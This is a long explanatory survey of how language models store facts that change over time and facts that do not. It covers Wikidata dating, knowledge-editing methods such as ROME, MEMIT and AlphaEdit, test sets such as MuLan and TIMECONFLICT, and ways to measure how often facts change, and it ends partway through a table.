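# Mutable and immutable facts in language models, and what the difference means for knowledge editing

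## Facts, relations and the ways of updating a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It learns facts from a very large collection of documents and can then answer many questions about people, places and organisations without looking anything up. Some of those facts go out of date. Knowledge editing is research into ways to replace individual facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

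A relation is mutable if its correct answer for a given person can change over time, as with spouse, and immutable if an answer stays true once it is true, as with place of birth. Suppose a model's training data end two years ago, when a novelist born in Lyon was married to a man named Paul and held French nationality. The model's answer for her place of birth is as accurate now as it was then, so if it is wrong, it was always wrong. Its answer for her spouse may have been right two years ago and wrong today, because she may have divorced, remarried or been widowed. Nationality is less clear-cut. Most people keep theirs for life, but the novelist may have become a Canadian citizen since then, and if she also kept her French citizenship, "French" is still true but incomplete.

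### Fact triples and their dates

Researchers who study knowledge editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). The subject and relation form a question, and the object is the answer. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023), a set of test questions for edited models, defines an edit as a pair of triples with the same subject and relation but different objects, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). A bare triple has no place for a date, so (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) does not show that it was true in 2020 but false in 2023.

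Many of the triples in this research come from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers and automated programs maintain and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Contributors can date a Wikidata statement with qualifiers, which are further pairs of a property and a value attached to the statement. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) writes these in square brackets after the triple, so a marriage that ended takes the form (s, spouse, v) [start time: 1975, end time: 1982]. Wikidata's page for the property *end time (P582)* defines it as the moment when a statement "stops being valid", and lists "divorced" and "left office" among its alternative names. With start and end times, a subject can have a series of objects under one relation, or the same object twice. *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) uses the example of Elizabeth Taylor, who married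 Richard Burton twice and has two spouse statements for him with different start and end times. Contributors can also rank statements. Frankfurt has many population figures, each with its own date, and the most recent is ranked "preferred" while the older ones stay in place.

The absence of an end date in Wikidata is weak evidence that a fact is permanent. Falquet and Aljalbout found that only about 20% of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements had a qualifier of any kind, such as a date, on 1 January 2025, and they interpret undated statements in several ways. The location of the 1969 Woodstock festival cannot change, so a date would be pointless. The Eiffel Tower has presumably had three floors since it was built. The Aletsch Glacier may be 900 metres thick only at present.

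Researchers test whether a model has stored a triple by turning the triple into text. Zhong and colleagues write a template for each relation and insert the subject, which gives either a sentence to complete ("The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is") or a question. They feed this prompt to the model and compare its continuation with the object. A query about a dated fact must also specify the time. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) used Wikidata's start and end dates to build a separate query for every year in which a fact held. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", the right completion is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. Where two objects overlapped in time, they accepted either. A date cue is wording in the prompt that fixes the time asked about, such as "As of 2024".

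### What the weights contain

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer without supporting text in the prompt. The term comes from the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge extends to the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

The single cutoff date that developers usually give can mislead. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes this reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a given resource, such as Wikipedia, that best matches the model's knowledge. It measures the model's perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) on versions of the same documents from different dates, and takes the date with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff. This date can be far from the reported one, partly because a web crawl contains text older than the crawl itself and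 partly because of complications in removing duplicate documents. A model with a stated cutoff two years ago may therefore give the novelist's marital status from some years before that.

Even with a sharp cutoff, a model would learn more than one answer to some questions, because its training text comes from many years. Developers generally shuffle this text, and Dhingra and colleagues point out that training usually ignores each document's date. In a 2017 article, LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers, and in a 2019 article he plays for the Lakers. Both articles were correct when written, and training pushes the model to predict both teams from nearly the same preceding words. Without a date, the best it can do is divide the probability between them. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging, and warn that it may leave the model with low confidence in any of the correct answers.

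The probability of each answer depends on how much text supports it, not on whether it is current. If a politician held one office for ten years and moved to another shortly before the cutoff, far more text will mention the old office. But Dhingra and colleagues note that web collections hold more recent documents than old ones, so a model may not learn facts from a thinly documented period at all. Documents from any year should agree on a person's place of birth, apart from mistakes.

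### Four ways to supply a new fact

The simplest remedy is an in-context edit, in which the user or developer puts the new fact in the prompt before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. The edit lasts only as long as that text stays in the prompt. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) includes this method as a baseline for more elaborate ones.

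A retrieval system keeps documents or a list of new facts outside the model, searches them for each question and automatically inserts what it finds into the prompt. MeLLo, a retrieval method that Zhong and colleagues built for knowledge editing, stores every edited fact in an external memory and prompts the model to split a complicated question into simpler ones. The model gives a tentative answer to each simpler question and checks it against the stored edits before going on.

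Fine-tuning continues training the model on new text using gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrections to the weights that produced the model. It can take in whole documents, but it can also damage facts that are not in the new text. For this reason, when Zhong and colleagues use fine-tuning as an editing method, they change only one layer of the network and limit how far its weights can move.

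A weight edit also changes the parameters, but the change is small and targets one fact or a batch of facts. The methods described below use a formula to calculate the final weight change directly.

What the model already encodes matters for all of these methods. Cohen and colleagues distinguish modifying a fact that the model already encodes from injecting one that it lacks. News of a wedding is a modification if the model encodes an earlier spouse and an injection if it encodes none. Some relations, such as sibling and occupation, allow several objects at once. For these, an injection should add the new object without changing the existing ones.

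### How a weight edit works

The best-known weight edits are based on a view of where a transformer, the standard design of language model, stores facts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately.

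In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a procedure they called causal tracing to look for where the model recalls a fact. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the internal states. Then they ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer "Seattle". In further noisy runs, they restored one clean state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The states with the strongest effect were at the end of the prompt, where the answer is about to appear, and at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. At the subject's name, the effect came mostly from the MLPs. They hypothesize that a middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties of that subject, which attention in later layers copies to the end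 of the prompt.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats $W$, the second weight matrix of one such MLP, as a key–value store in which the input vector is the key and the output vector is the value. ROME changes the model's location for the Space Needle to Paris in three steps.

1. It computes the key $k$ by running short texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averaging the vector that reaches $W$ at the last token of the name. The texts have random openings, so that the key does not depend on any particular context.
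2. It searches for a value $v$ which, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the search holds the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the thing remains a tower. No weights have changed yet.
3. It writes the new pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

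The factor $v - Wk$ is the difference between the desired value and the value that the old matrix returns. When the new matrix is multiplied by $k$, the fraction equals 1 and the output is exactly $v$. Any other key $k'$ receives the same correction scaled by $k^{\top}C^{-1}k' / k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which is small when $k'$ has little in common with $k$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. Including $C$ reduces the change in directions that are common among the keys of other subjects.

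ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), writes thousands at once and spreads the change roughly equally over several middle layers, six of them in the open model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that both methods aim to preserve the outputs for old keys while producing the desired outputs for the edited ones. ROME requires the new output to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total error on old and new keys, with a setting for how much the old ones count. MEMIT also requires that no two edits in a batch give different objects to the same subject and relation. In the MEMIT paper's example, a batch that has Michael Jordan playing baseball cannot also have him playing soccer. The same rule would prevent a batch from storing his past and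 present sports as separate facts.

MEMIT's compromise allows some damage to old facts. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to prevent this by projecting each change onto the null space of the keys to be preserved before applying it. This removes every part of the change that would act on those keys. What remains gives zero when multiplied by any preserved key, so the key still produces its old value. In practice, the protection is incomplete. The preserved keys come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and because real data seldom yield exact zeros, the method treats sufficiently small numbers as zero. The sample is also fixed before editing starts, so the guarantee covers only the facts in it, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) stress in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

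Fang and colleagues describe a key as encoding the subject and the relation together, but in ROME it encodes only the subject. This is because ROME reads the key at the subject's name, and these models process each token using only what precedes it. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the relation comes after the name, so it cannot affect the key and enters through the value instead. A date cue placed after the name cannot affect the key either.

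### Testing an edit

Efficacy, one of the three things usually tested after a weight edit, is success on the prompt used for the edit. For zsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, Meng and colleagues require the new object to be the model's top answer. For CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 deliberately false edits, they require only that the new object become more probable than the old one, so an edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" can pass with "Paris" at 2% and "Seattle" at 1%. Scores from the two sets are therefore not comparable.

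The paraphrase test, also called generalization, applies the same criterion to rewordings of the prompt. An edit that works for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but fails for "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" has changed little more than the model's response to one wording.

Specificity measures whether an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. CounterFact tests this with questions about neighbouring subjects for which the old object is true. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. This test is harder to pass than one on randomly chosen facts, because an imprecise edit is most likely to also change what the model says about similar subjects. Many papers also measure fluency by how repetitive the edited model's text has become.

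Some facts should change along with the edited one. When Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence change too. Cohen and colleagues test whether a model makes such changes and whether it preserves facts that should stay the same, such as a person's existing siblings when a new one is added. Zhong and colleagues test chains of facts. After an edit to the head of government, for example, the model should give a different answer to who is married to the British Prime Minister. None of these test questions includes a date, so a model edited from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak can pass them all and still name Sunak as the prime minister of 2020.

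## What makes a relation mutable

A model that names Rishi Sunak as the prime minister of 2020 has lost an answer that was right for that year. Correcting a place of birth carries no such risk, because nobody has an earlier one. To state the difference exactly, let $O(s, r, t)$ be the set of objects that are correct for subject $s$ and relation $r$ at time $t$. A relation is immutable if no object ever leaves this set:

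$$o \in O(s, r, t_1) \;\Rightarrow\; o \in O(s, r, t_2) \quad \text{for every } t_2 > t_1$$

A relation is mutable if an object that is correct for a subject can later stop being correct. "Head of government" is mutable because, for example, Boris Johnson stopped being the United Kingdom's head of government in 2022. "Place of birth" is immutable because nothing that happens to a novelist born in Lyon can change where she was born.

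This definition permits additions. An actor who wins a second award still has the first, so "award received" is immutable, even though a complete list of the actor's awards may need updating. Other papers use different criteria. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) call a subject and property stable over an interval only if the set of objects is the same at both ends, so a new award counts as a change. *Remembering Through Change* (2026), which presents a long-term memory for AI agents, includes a prompt that tells a model to report a change only when one property of one thing has different values at different times, such as a location that goes from the kitchen to the bedroom. Rewordings of the same value and new details about other properties do not count.

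### Several objects at once, or one after another

Cardinality is the number of objects that a relation can have for one subject at the same time. France borders several countries at once, while the United Kingdom has one head of government at a time but has had many. In undated text the two cases look alike, since both pair one subject with several objects.

In *Identifying Constant and Unique Relations by using Time-Series Text*, Takaku, Kaji and colleagues (2012) tried to separate mutable from immutable relations automatically. They call a relation constant if, for most subjects, the object does not depend on time, and unique if most subjects have only one object at any given moment. Their examples show that the two properties are independent.

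| | One object at a time | Several objects at once |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | "was born in" | "flows through" (the Moselle, Germany) |
| Not constant | "'s president is" | "sells" (Pentax, the K-5 camera) |

The combination determines what a database should do with a newly extracted fact. Under constant relations, the database can simply accumulate facts. A new president should replace the old one, but a new Pentax camera may be sold alongside the K-5. Both definitions include the word "most" because there may be a country whose president has never changed.

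Takaku and colleagues collected 2.3 billion sentences from Japanese blog posts written between February 2006 and September 2011, and three annotators labelled 1,000 relations from them. Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.346 for constancy and 0.428 for uniqueness, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators often had different kinds of object in mind. For example, "was born in" can take a place or a date.

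The main idea of the method is that the objects of a constant relation should occur in similar proportions whenever people write about the subject. For each relation, the researchers took the $N = 100$ most frequent subjects, counted the objects that bloggers mentioned with each subject in a given window of time, and compared windows by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two windows have the same proportions and 0 when they share no objects. For "belongs to" with the footballer Keisuke Honda as subject, the counts differ greatly between 2008 and 2010, because he moved from VVV Venlo to CSKA Moscow. Nobody knows in advance which two windows will fall on either side of a change, so the method compares all of them and records the average, maximum and minimum similarity. The minimum, for example, is

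$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e \in E_N(r)} \; \min_{w_1, w_2} \; \cos\big(F_{w_1}(r,e),\, F_{w_2}(r,e)\big)$$

where $E_N(r)$ is the set of frequent subjects and $F_w(r,e)$ lists the object counts for subject $e$ in window $w$. Windows of one, three, six and twelve months give twelve such numbers per relation. The classifier also received linguistic clues. Words such as "ex-", "former" and "next" suggest that a relation is not constant, as does frequent use of the past tense. For uniqueness, the clues were the number of different objects within a window, the lead of the most frequent object over the runner-up, and phrases that list objects together, as in "France borders on Italy and Spain".

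The classifier did better than the baselines on both tasks. The baseline for constancy compared only the first and last months, and the one for uniqueness was an earlier method that ignored dates. Takaku and colleagues report the results as curves of precision (the share of flagged relations that are right) against recall (the share of right ones that the method finds), without a summary score, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Dates can help with uniqueness because a company that has moved its headquarters seems to have two of them unless the counts are separated by period.

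The errors show how easily other things can be mistaken for a change. "America" and "USA" looked like two successive objects. Bloggers wrote about Will Smith's son Jaden but never about his other sons, which may be why the classifier took "'s son is" for a unique relation. Relations that take longer than six years to change looked constant because the blog posts covered less than six years. Any label based on observed changes needs a record longer than the usual time between those changes.

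### Disputed facts and mistaken records

Training text can also contain two answers because its writers disagree. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions for language models, distinguishes static facts, temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. Its disputable facts come from the edit histories of articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial. Where one editor changed a word and the next edit restored the earlier text, the two words became candidate answers to a question. The researchers discarded edits by anonymous users, to exclude vandalism, and pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. Annotators checked the rest, which left 694 questions. Both answers to such a question are given for the same date, so specifying a date does not help to choose between them.

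Wikidata also has separate qualifiers for time and doubt. Falquet and Aljalbout put start and end times in a category of context, which limits where or when a statement holds, and put qualifiers such as "hypothesis" and "disputed" in a category of uncertainty. Dates occur in both categories. Plato's date of birth, for example, has an earliest date of 428 BCE and a latest date of 427 BCE because the date is fixed but unknown. Some facts are both mutable and disputable. Takaku and colleagues count a country that might have two presidents during a civil war as a rare exception to uniqueness. If each side recognises only its own president, then who is president is also disputed.

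A correction replaces an answer that was never true, and immutable facts need corrections as much as any others. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a site where developers plan changes to Wikidata, one participant observed that the statement that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* cannot go out of date and could only turn out to be wrong. Under Wikidata's ranking guidelines, a statement that was never correct gets the rank "deprecated", even if people once believed it. A value that used to be correct is not deprecated and gets start and end times instead.

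An edit history alone does not show which facts changed in the world, because some edits add old facts late or correct errors. Shrinivasan and Razniewski sorted Wikidata edits into these three kinds. Of 27 edits to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's entry in 2018, two recorded real changes, such as his move to Juventus. Ten were late additions, including his father, and 15 were corrections, including a revision of his height from 185 to 185.4 centimetres. They also inspected 200 edits from 2020 to Premier League footballers' entries, 50 for each of four properties. Of these, 9% recorded real changes, 62% were late additions and 29% were corrections. Even for a player's team, only 17% of edits recorded real changes.

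The best automatic sign of a real change was a new value dated within the study period, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.87. A new object appearing beside existing ones had the same recall but a precision of only 0.23. These figures come from one profession and four properties, but they are a reason to be cautious about any measure of mutability that counts edits, as Marjanović and colleagues do for their temporal facts.

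### The three classes of MuLan

MuLan (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely discussed test set for mutability in language models. It has 35 Wikidata relations, each with up to 1,500 well-known subjects, and about 47,000 subject-relation pairs in all. The researchers started from two older collections, one with mostly immutable relations and one with only mutable ones, and added candidates from Wikidata. They used the average number of recorded objects to separate immutable relations with one object from those with several. The table lists each class from the lowest average to the highest.

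| Immutable, one object | Average objects | Immutable, several objects | Average objects | Mutable | Average objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| location of formation | 1.02 | country of citizenship | 1.35 | work location | 1.94 |
| place of birth | 1.06 | languages spoken | 1.59 | unmarried partner | 1.95 |
| native language | 1.06 | instrument | 1.79 | residence | 1.97 |
| place of death | 1.08 | field of work | 2.37 | employer | 2.15 |
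| continent | 1.08 | educated at | 2.39 | director or manager | 2.20 |
| capital | 1.11 | genre | 2.98 | party chief representative | 2.34 |
| country of origin | 1.19 | shares border with | 6.39 | record label | 2.60 |
| headquarters location | 1.20 | award received | 7.56 | chairperson | 2.85 |
| original language | 1.24 | twinned administrative body | 9.13 | officeholder | 2.91 |
| original broadcaster | 1.24 | diplomatic relation | 25.85 | head coach | 3.59 |
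| religion or worldview | 1.27 | | | head of government | 3.63 |
| named after | 1.28 | | | position held | 4.18 |
| | | | | member of sports team | 7.17 |

The middle class, immutable relations with several correct answers, serves as a control. Suppose a model is less confident about employers than about places of birth. It may have learned that employers change, or it may only have divided its probability among the several employers listed for each person in its training data. In shuffled training text, the countries that border France look much like the clubs of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, who has played for both Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain. If the number of answers alone explained the lower confidence, models should be about as confident about football teams as about borders. Fierro and colleagues found that the six models they tested were less confident about mutable facts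 than about either immutable class.

How well the control works depends on how well the classes match. Fierro and colleagues checked that the mutable relations and the immutable ones with several objects have similar average numbers of objects. The medians in the table are close, at about 2.7 for the control class and 2.6 for the mutable class. The means differ more, at 6.1 and 3.0, mostly because of diplomatic relations. Mutable and immutable relations also differ in the kind of answer they take. Seven of the 13 mutable relations have a person as their object, such as a head coach or a chairperson, while among the 22 immutable relations only "named after" regularly does. A model might respond differently to questions about people for reasons unrelated to time.

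### Relations that do not fit their class

Several relations that MuLan classes as immutable can change. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to what is now Astana in 1997. People convert to another religion or give theirs up. Companies move their headquarters, and Takaku and colleagues had used "is headquartered in" as their example of a relation that is unique but not constant. Citizenship is harder to place. If the novelist adds a Canadian nationality to her French one, that is a matter of cardinality, but if she renounces the French one, "French" leaves the set and the relation has behaved as a mutable one. We can't tell from an average of 1.35 countries per person how many people have added a nationality and how many have renounced one.

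The average may be part of the problem, because it measures how often Wikidata records a second object. Most countries have only one recorded capital, so a relation that rarely changes scores nearly the same as one that cannot change. The two immutable classes also have close scores where they meet, with "named after" at 1.28 in one and citizenship at 1.35 in the other.

The control class fits a strict definition least well. Of its ten relations, only "educated at" and "award received" are clearly immutable, because they record past events. The other eight mostly describe present conditions that tend to last but can change. States break off diplomatic relations, borders move, towns end their twinning agreements, and researchers change fields.

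MuLan's list of mutable relations includes unmarried partner but not spouse, although marriage is one of the most common examples of a fact that changes. Fierro and colleagues don't explain the omission. MuLan therefore provides no direct evidence on marriages, and its results for unmarried partners may not apply to them, since journalists and databases probably record partnerships less consistently than weddings and divorces.

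MuLan's results still have value, because changeable relations in the immutable classes make those classes more like the mutable one, which should shrink a difference between them rather than create it. With these cases included, though, MuLan mostly compares relations whose objects are often replaced with relations whose objects are seldom replaced. A model could therefore tell them apart by how often their objects change, without representing whether they can change.

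Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, using twinned cities as an example. They tested classifiers on questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant. Linguists had labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. A classifier built on MuLan's labels averaged 0.340 on weighted F1, a score that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.637 for random guessing and 0.906 for the researchers' own classifier. They suggest that oversimplified assumptions in the training data explain the poor result. That is plausible, but the MuLan classifier was also trained on short facts from Wikidata and tested on free-form questions, while the researchers' classifier was trained on questions like those in the test. The low score could therefore come from bad labels, unfamiliar wording or both.

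### How the subject and the wording matter

Most facts about a person, company or state become fixed when the person dies or the company or state ceases to exist, even if the relation is mutable. Employer is a mutable relation, for example, but Albert Einstein's employer can no longer change. Belgrade will likewise remain the last capital of Yugoslavia. Wikidata's "end time" property also covers the moment when "an entity ceases to exist".

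Shrinivasan and Razniewski assign stability to a subject and property together. Einstein's children and Tesla's founders are stable, while Tesla's board members are not. They found that a death or dissolution date is a useful sign of stability, but a lack of edits to the subject's Wikipedia page is almost unrelated to it. Some facts about a dead person can still change, as when a family moves the remains to another cemetery. Records can also be corrected after a death, for example if a historian discovers that a long-dead painter was born in a different town.

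A person's death can change the answer to a question about them and then fix it permanently. Pletenev and colleagues give the example of a question from an older test set about where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works. The reference answer is the United Nations, but their updated answer for 2025 is that he has died, which cannot change again. A model can recognise the question as settled only if its training data includes the death, so it will miss a death that came after its knowledge cutoff.

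Whether a fact is mutable can depend on how it is worded. "She is married to Paul" describes a state that may end, while "She married Paul in 1990" describes an event that a divorce does not undo. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, assign a duration of four years to the statement that the last Summer Olympics were in Athens, because the next Games made it false. The statement would have stayed true if it had said "the 2004 Summer Olympics" instead of "the last". The names of some MuLan relations also make facts immutable. For example, a programme can move to another broadcaster, but its original broadcaster stays the same.

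The correct answer to an undated question is $O(s, r, t)$, where $t$ is the time someone asks it. A date cue fixes $t$, and later events cannot change the set for that date. Wikidata gives Peoria a population of 190,985 on 1 April 2020. Later growth makes that figure out of date as an answer to "How many people live in Peoria?", but it is wrong for that day only if there was a counting error. Every mutable fact therefore has a dated version that is immutable, and an update that replaces the old answer for all dates overwrites that version too.

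### Labelling relations or labelling facts

Researchers can label a whole relation as "mutable" or label each fact separately. Labelling relations takes much less work. Fierro and colleagues needed 35 decisions to label about 47,000 queries. *PRISM Edit* (2026) tests edits that should give one answer for the past and another for the present. It started with the 21,919 records of CounterFact and kept only those from 12 time-sensitive relations, such as employer and head of state. This left 6,219 records, and nobody had to research the individual subjects. A relation label also covers subjects that nobody has looked at yet, such as a company founded last week.

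*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) illustrates how even a rough label by type can help. It describes a medical database that gives each type of fact its own shelf life, and works through an invented case of a cancer patient. With a single 90-day scale for every fact, old blood pressure readings rank above a 160-day-old result for a genetic mutation, although the patient still has the mutation. With a shelf life of more than ten years for mutations, the result ranks second, after the current treatment, and the blood pressure readings' scores drop to zero. Any system that treats age alone as a sign that a fact is out of date can make the same mistake as the single scale.

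Someone still has to decide which relations are mutable, and automatic rules for deciding lead to the confusions described above. Shrinivasan and Razniewski call a property unstable if it has changed at least once for 5% of the subjects of a given class, such as actors or companies. They tried three ways of counting changes and compared the results with their own judgement in five classes. Counting edits did badly, with F1 scores between 0 and 0.48. Counting a subject's objects found nearly all the unstable properties, with recall of at least 0.88, but 14% to 20% of the properties it flagged were stable, presumably because some stable properties have several objects at once. Counting only dated objects flagged no stable properties, but it missed between a quarter and three fifths of the unstable ones, because many changeable facts on Wikidata have no dates.

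The argument for labelling facts individually is that facts with the same relation can differ greatly in how likely they are to change. *ChroKnowledge* (2024), a set of test questions about facts tied to dates, contains similar numbers of changing and unchanging facts from the same eight relations. Zhang and Choi argue that estimating how long a fact will last requires knowledge about its subject. To judge how long LeBron James will play for his team, a system must know that he is a basketball player and that basketball players often change teams every few years. Wikidata uses the same relation to link a 22-year-old footballer and a retired one to their clubs, although the retired player is much less likely to transfer.

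Shrinivasan and Razniewski tested how much such information helps. A simple classifier used the words of a footballer's Wikipedia article to tell whether the player had changed teams between 2017 and 2020. It achieved an F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Using only the player's age, it scored 0.75. For the head coaches of football clubs, it scored only 0.64 from the article text. The articles dated from the end of the period, and words such as "2018" and "2019" counted as evidence of a change, so the classifier was partly detecting transfers that had already happened. This makes it more useful for finding outdated entries in a database than for predicting which of a model's answers will go out of date next.

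Labeling single questions can also handle wording that matches no relation in a database. Pletenev and colleagues' 4,757 questions include superlatives such as the biggest star in the sky, which even their own classifier often got wrong. But linguists had to write and check the answers. *ChroKnowledge* also labels single facts, but it calls a fact static if its object did not change during the recorded period, so a "static" fact could still change the following year.

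The relation is a sensible default for deciding how to update a model, because it indicates whether an old answer is likely to have been true once. The exceptions are subjects that no longer exist and questions that specify a date. Facts about particular subjects are more useful for deciding which answers to check first, but their labels have to be kept up to date. For example, a question about a living politician's office is mutable only until the politician dies.

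## How often facts of different relations change

A country's capital and a footballer's club can both change, but most countries keep a capital for far longer than a footballer stays at a club. It therefore helps to measure mutability as a rate, which is the number of real changes divided by the total observation time for all the facts. For example, if 1,000 companies appoint 600 new chief executives over three years, there are 600 changes in 3,000 company-years. The rate is 0.2 changes per company per year, which corresponds to an average tenure of five years.

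The count should include only changes in the world, and the total time should include companies that kept the same chief executive throughout. Most published collections of changed facts fail at least one of these conditions.

### Comparing two snapshots

Wikidata regularly releases complete copies of its database, so researchers can look for changed facts by comparing an old copy with a newer one. However, a difference between them may be a real change, a late addition or a correction. Shrinivasan and Razniewski give the invented example of John, who has no recorded siblings in 2019 and four in 2020, presumably because an editor added siblings he already had.

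The share of real changes varied greatly between properties in a sample of 200 edits checked by hand, 50 for each property. The sample came from 4,429 differences in the entries of 2,533 Premier League players.

| Property | Real change | Late addition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of sports team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award won | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Participated in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country for sport | 0% | 76% | 24% |

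Counting every difference in the team property as a transfer would overstate the rate of transfers about sixfold. For "participated in", the overstatement would be about fiftyfold, although that figure is based on a single real change. Because the error varies so much between properties, raw differences can't reliably rank relations from slow to fast. The samples are also small, so even if none of 50 differences is a real change, the true share of real changes could be up to about 6%.

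Start dates identified real changes of team without error in this sample, but footballers' teams are unusually well documented. At least one team was dated for 99% of players, while the property with the next most dates, number of matches played, was dated for only 3.9%. Shrinivasan and Razniewski also tried treating several additions on the same day as a sign that an editor was filling in old facts. This method had a precision of only 0.08, possibly because a real change prompts editors to update the rest of the entry too.

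When Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 to build *MQUAKE*, they found that most differences came from Wikidata reorganising its own categories. For example, the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie* was reclassified from "encyclopedia" to "written work". They therefore picked by hand six relations, such as head of government, whose differences usually matched real events. This is a sensible way to collect genuine updates for a test, but it cannot show how fast relations change in general.

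Snapshots can also hide real changes. Comparing a 2021 snapshot with one from 2023 shows Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson but misses Liz Truss, who was prime minister for seven weeks in between. Comparing releases also misses edits that someone reverses within a few days (Schmelzeisen, Dima and Staab, 2021). Their dataset, *Wikidated 1.0*, records Wikidata's revision history up to June 2021 as a sequence of additions and deletions.

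A complete history still needs sorting into real changes and other edits. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) processed 2.3 billion revisions of about 121 million entries, up to June 2025. They set aside scholarly articles, astronomical objects and entries with few changes. Among the remaining 31 million entries, Jack London's novel *The Call of the Wild* had the most revisions, with 14,302. The property that lists its editions and translations had changed 22,238 times. For the scholarly articles, 91% of the changes to values were new statements, and bots made 70% of the revisions. These figures are poor measures of how often facts about a book or an article stop being true.

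### New, obsolete and static facts

In *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) used dates to sort the differences between Wikidata on 4 January 2021 and on 27 February 2023. They first removed material likely to produce false differences, including deprecated statements and geographical coordinates, which might differ merely because of rounding. They also kept only subjects and objects with a Wikipedia article.

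Their rules then label each triple as new, obsolete or static. A new fact became true between the two dates, an obsolete fact was true at the first date but no longer true at the second, and a static fact was true at both. For Cristiano Ronaldo's teams, Al-Nassr is new, Juventus is obsolete and the Portuguese national team is static. The rules rely mainly on start and end times. If a relation allows only one value at a time, a new value can also make the previous one obsolete, even if the previous one has no end date. The rules ignore any fact that began and ended between the two dates. If the rules can't classify one of the triples for a subject and relation, the researchers discard all the triples for that pair.

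This left 327,688 updates, each covering one subject and relation.

| Type of update | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A relation new to an existing subject | 155,105 | 47% |
| A fact about a new subject | 132,857 | 41% |
| One object replaces another | 32,875 | 10% |
| An object ends without a successor | 2,798 | 1% |
| A new object joins existing ones | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Other | 2,520 | 1% |

Only about 11% of the updates simply involve an old answer going out of date, whether or not a new answer replaces it. Most of the rest add facts, such as the date of a recent death or the details of a newly founded company. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that some relations that seem new for a subject may just have been missing from the older copy, such as the population of a little-known village.

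Population figures also make up most of the replacements, roughly 24,000 of the 32,875. This estimate is based on a smaller test set of 10,412 replacements, for which the researchers kept only about one in 14 of the population updates. A town's population changes with every birth and death, but Wikidata changes only when someone publishes and enters a new figure, so the measured rate for such relations mostly reflects how often new figures are published.

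*WikiFactDiff* is a better source of real updates than a raw comparison, but it doesn't provide rates of change either. It excludes every group in which all the facts were static, and calculating a rate requires counting those cases. The excluded groups probably also include real changes that nobody had dated.

### Dated changes in TIMECONFLICT

*PRISM Edit* introduces TIMECONFLICT, a test set for editing facts that have changed. It covers only 24 relations, compared with 675 in *WikiFactDiff*, but it includes a count of changes for each relation. To build it, *PRISM Edit* took 100 candidate properties from Wikidata and extracted the statements with dates. For each subject with an object that started after 1 January 2023, it paired that object with the most recent different object before it. It then removed duplicates and kept the relations with at least ten such pairs, which gave 22,708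 records.

| Relation | Records | Relation | Records | Relation | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| employer | 8,747 | chairperson | 356 | participant | 49 |
| position held | 5,538 | member of | 167 | political party | 44 |
| member of sports team | 2,167 | educated at | 165 | original broadcaster | 35 |
| award received | 1,519 | director or manager | 124 | spouse | 25 |
| administrative territory | 1,236 | has part | 123 | parent organisation | 17 |
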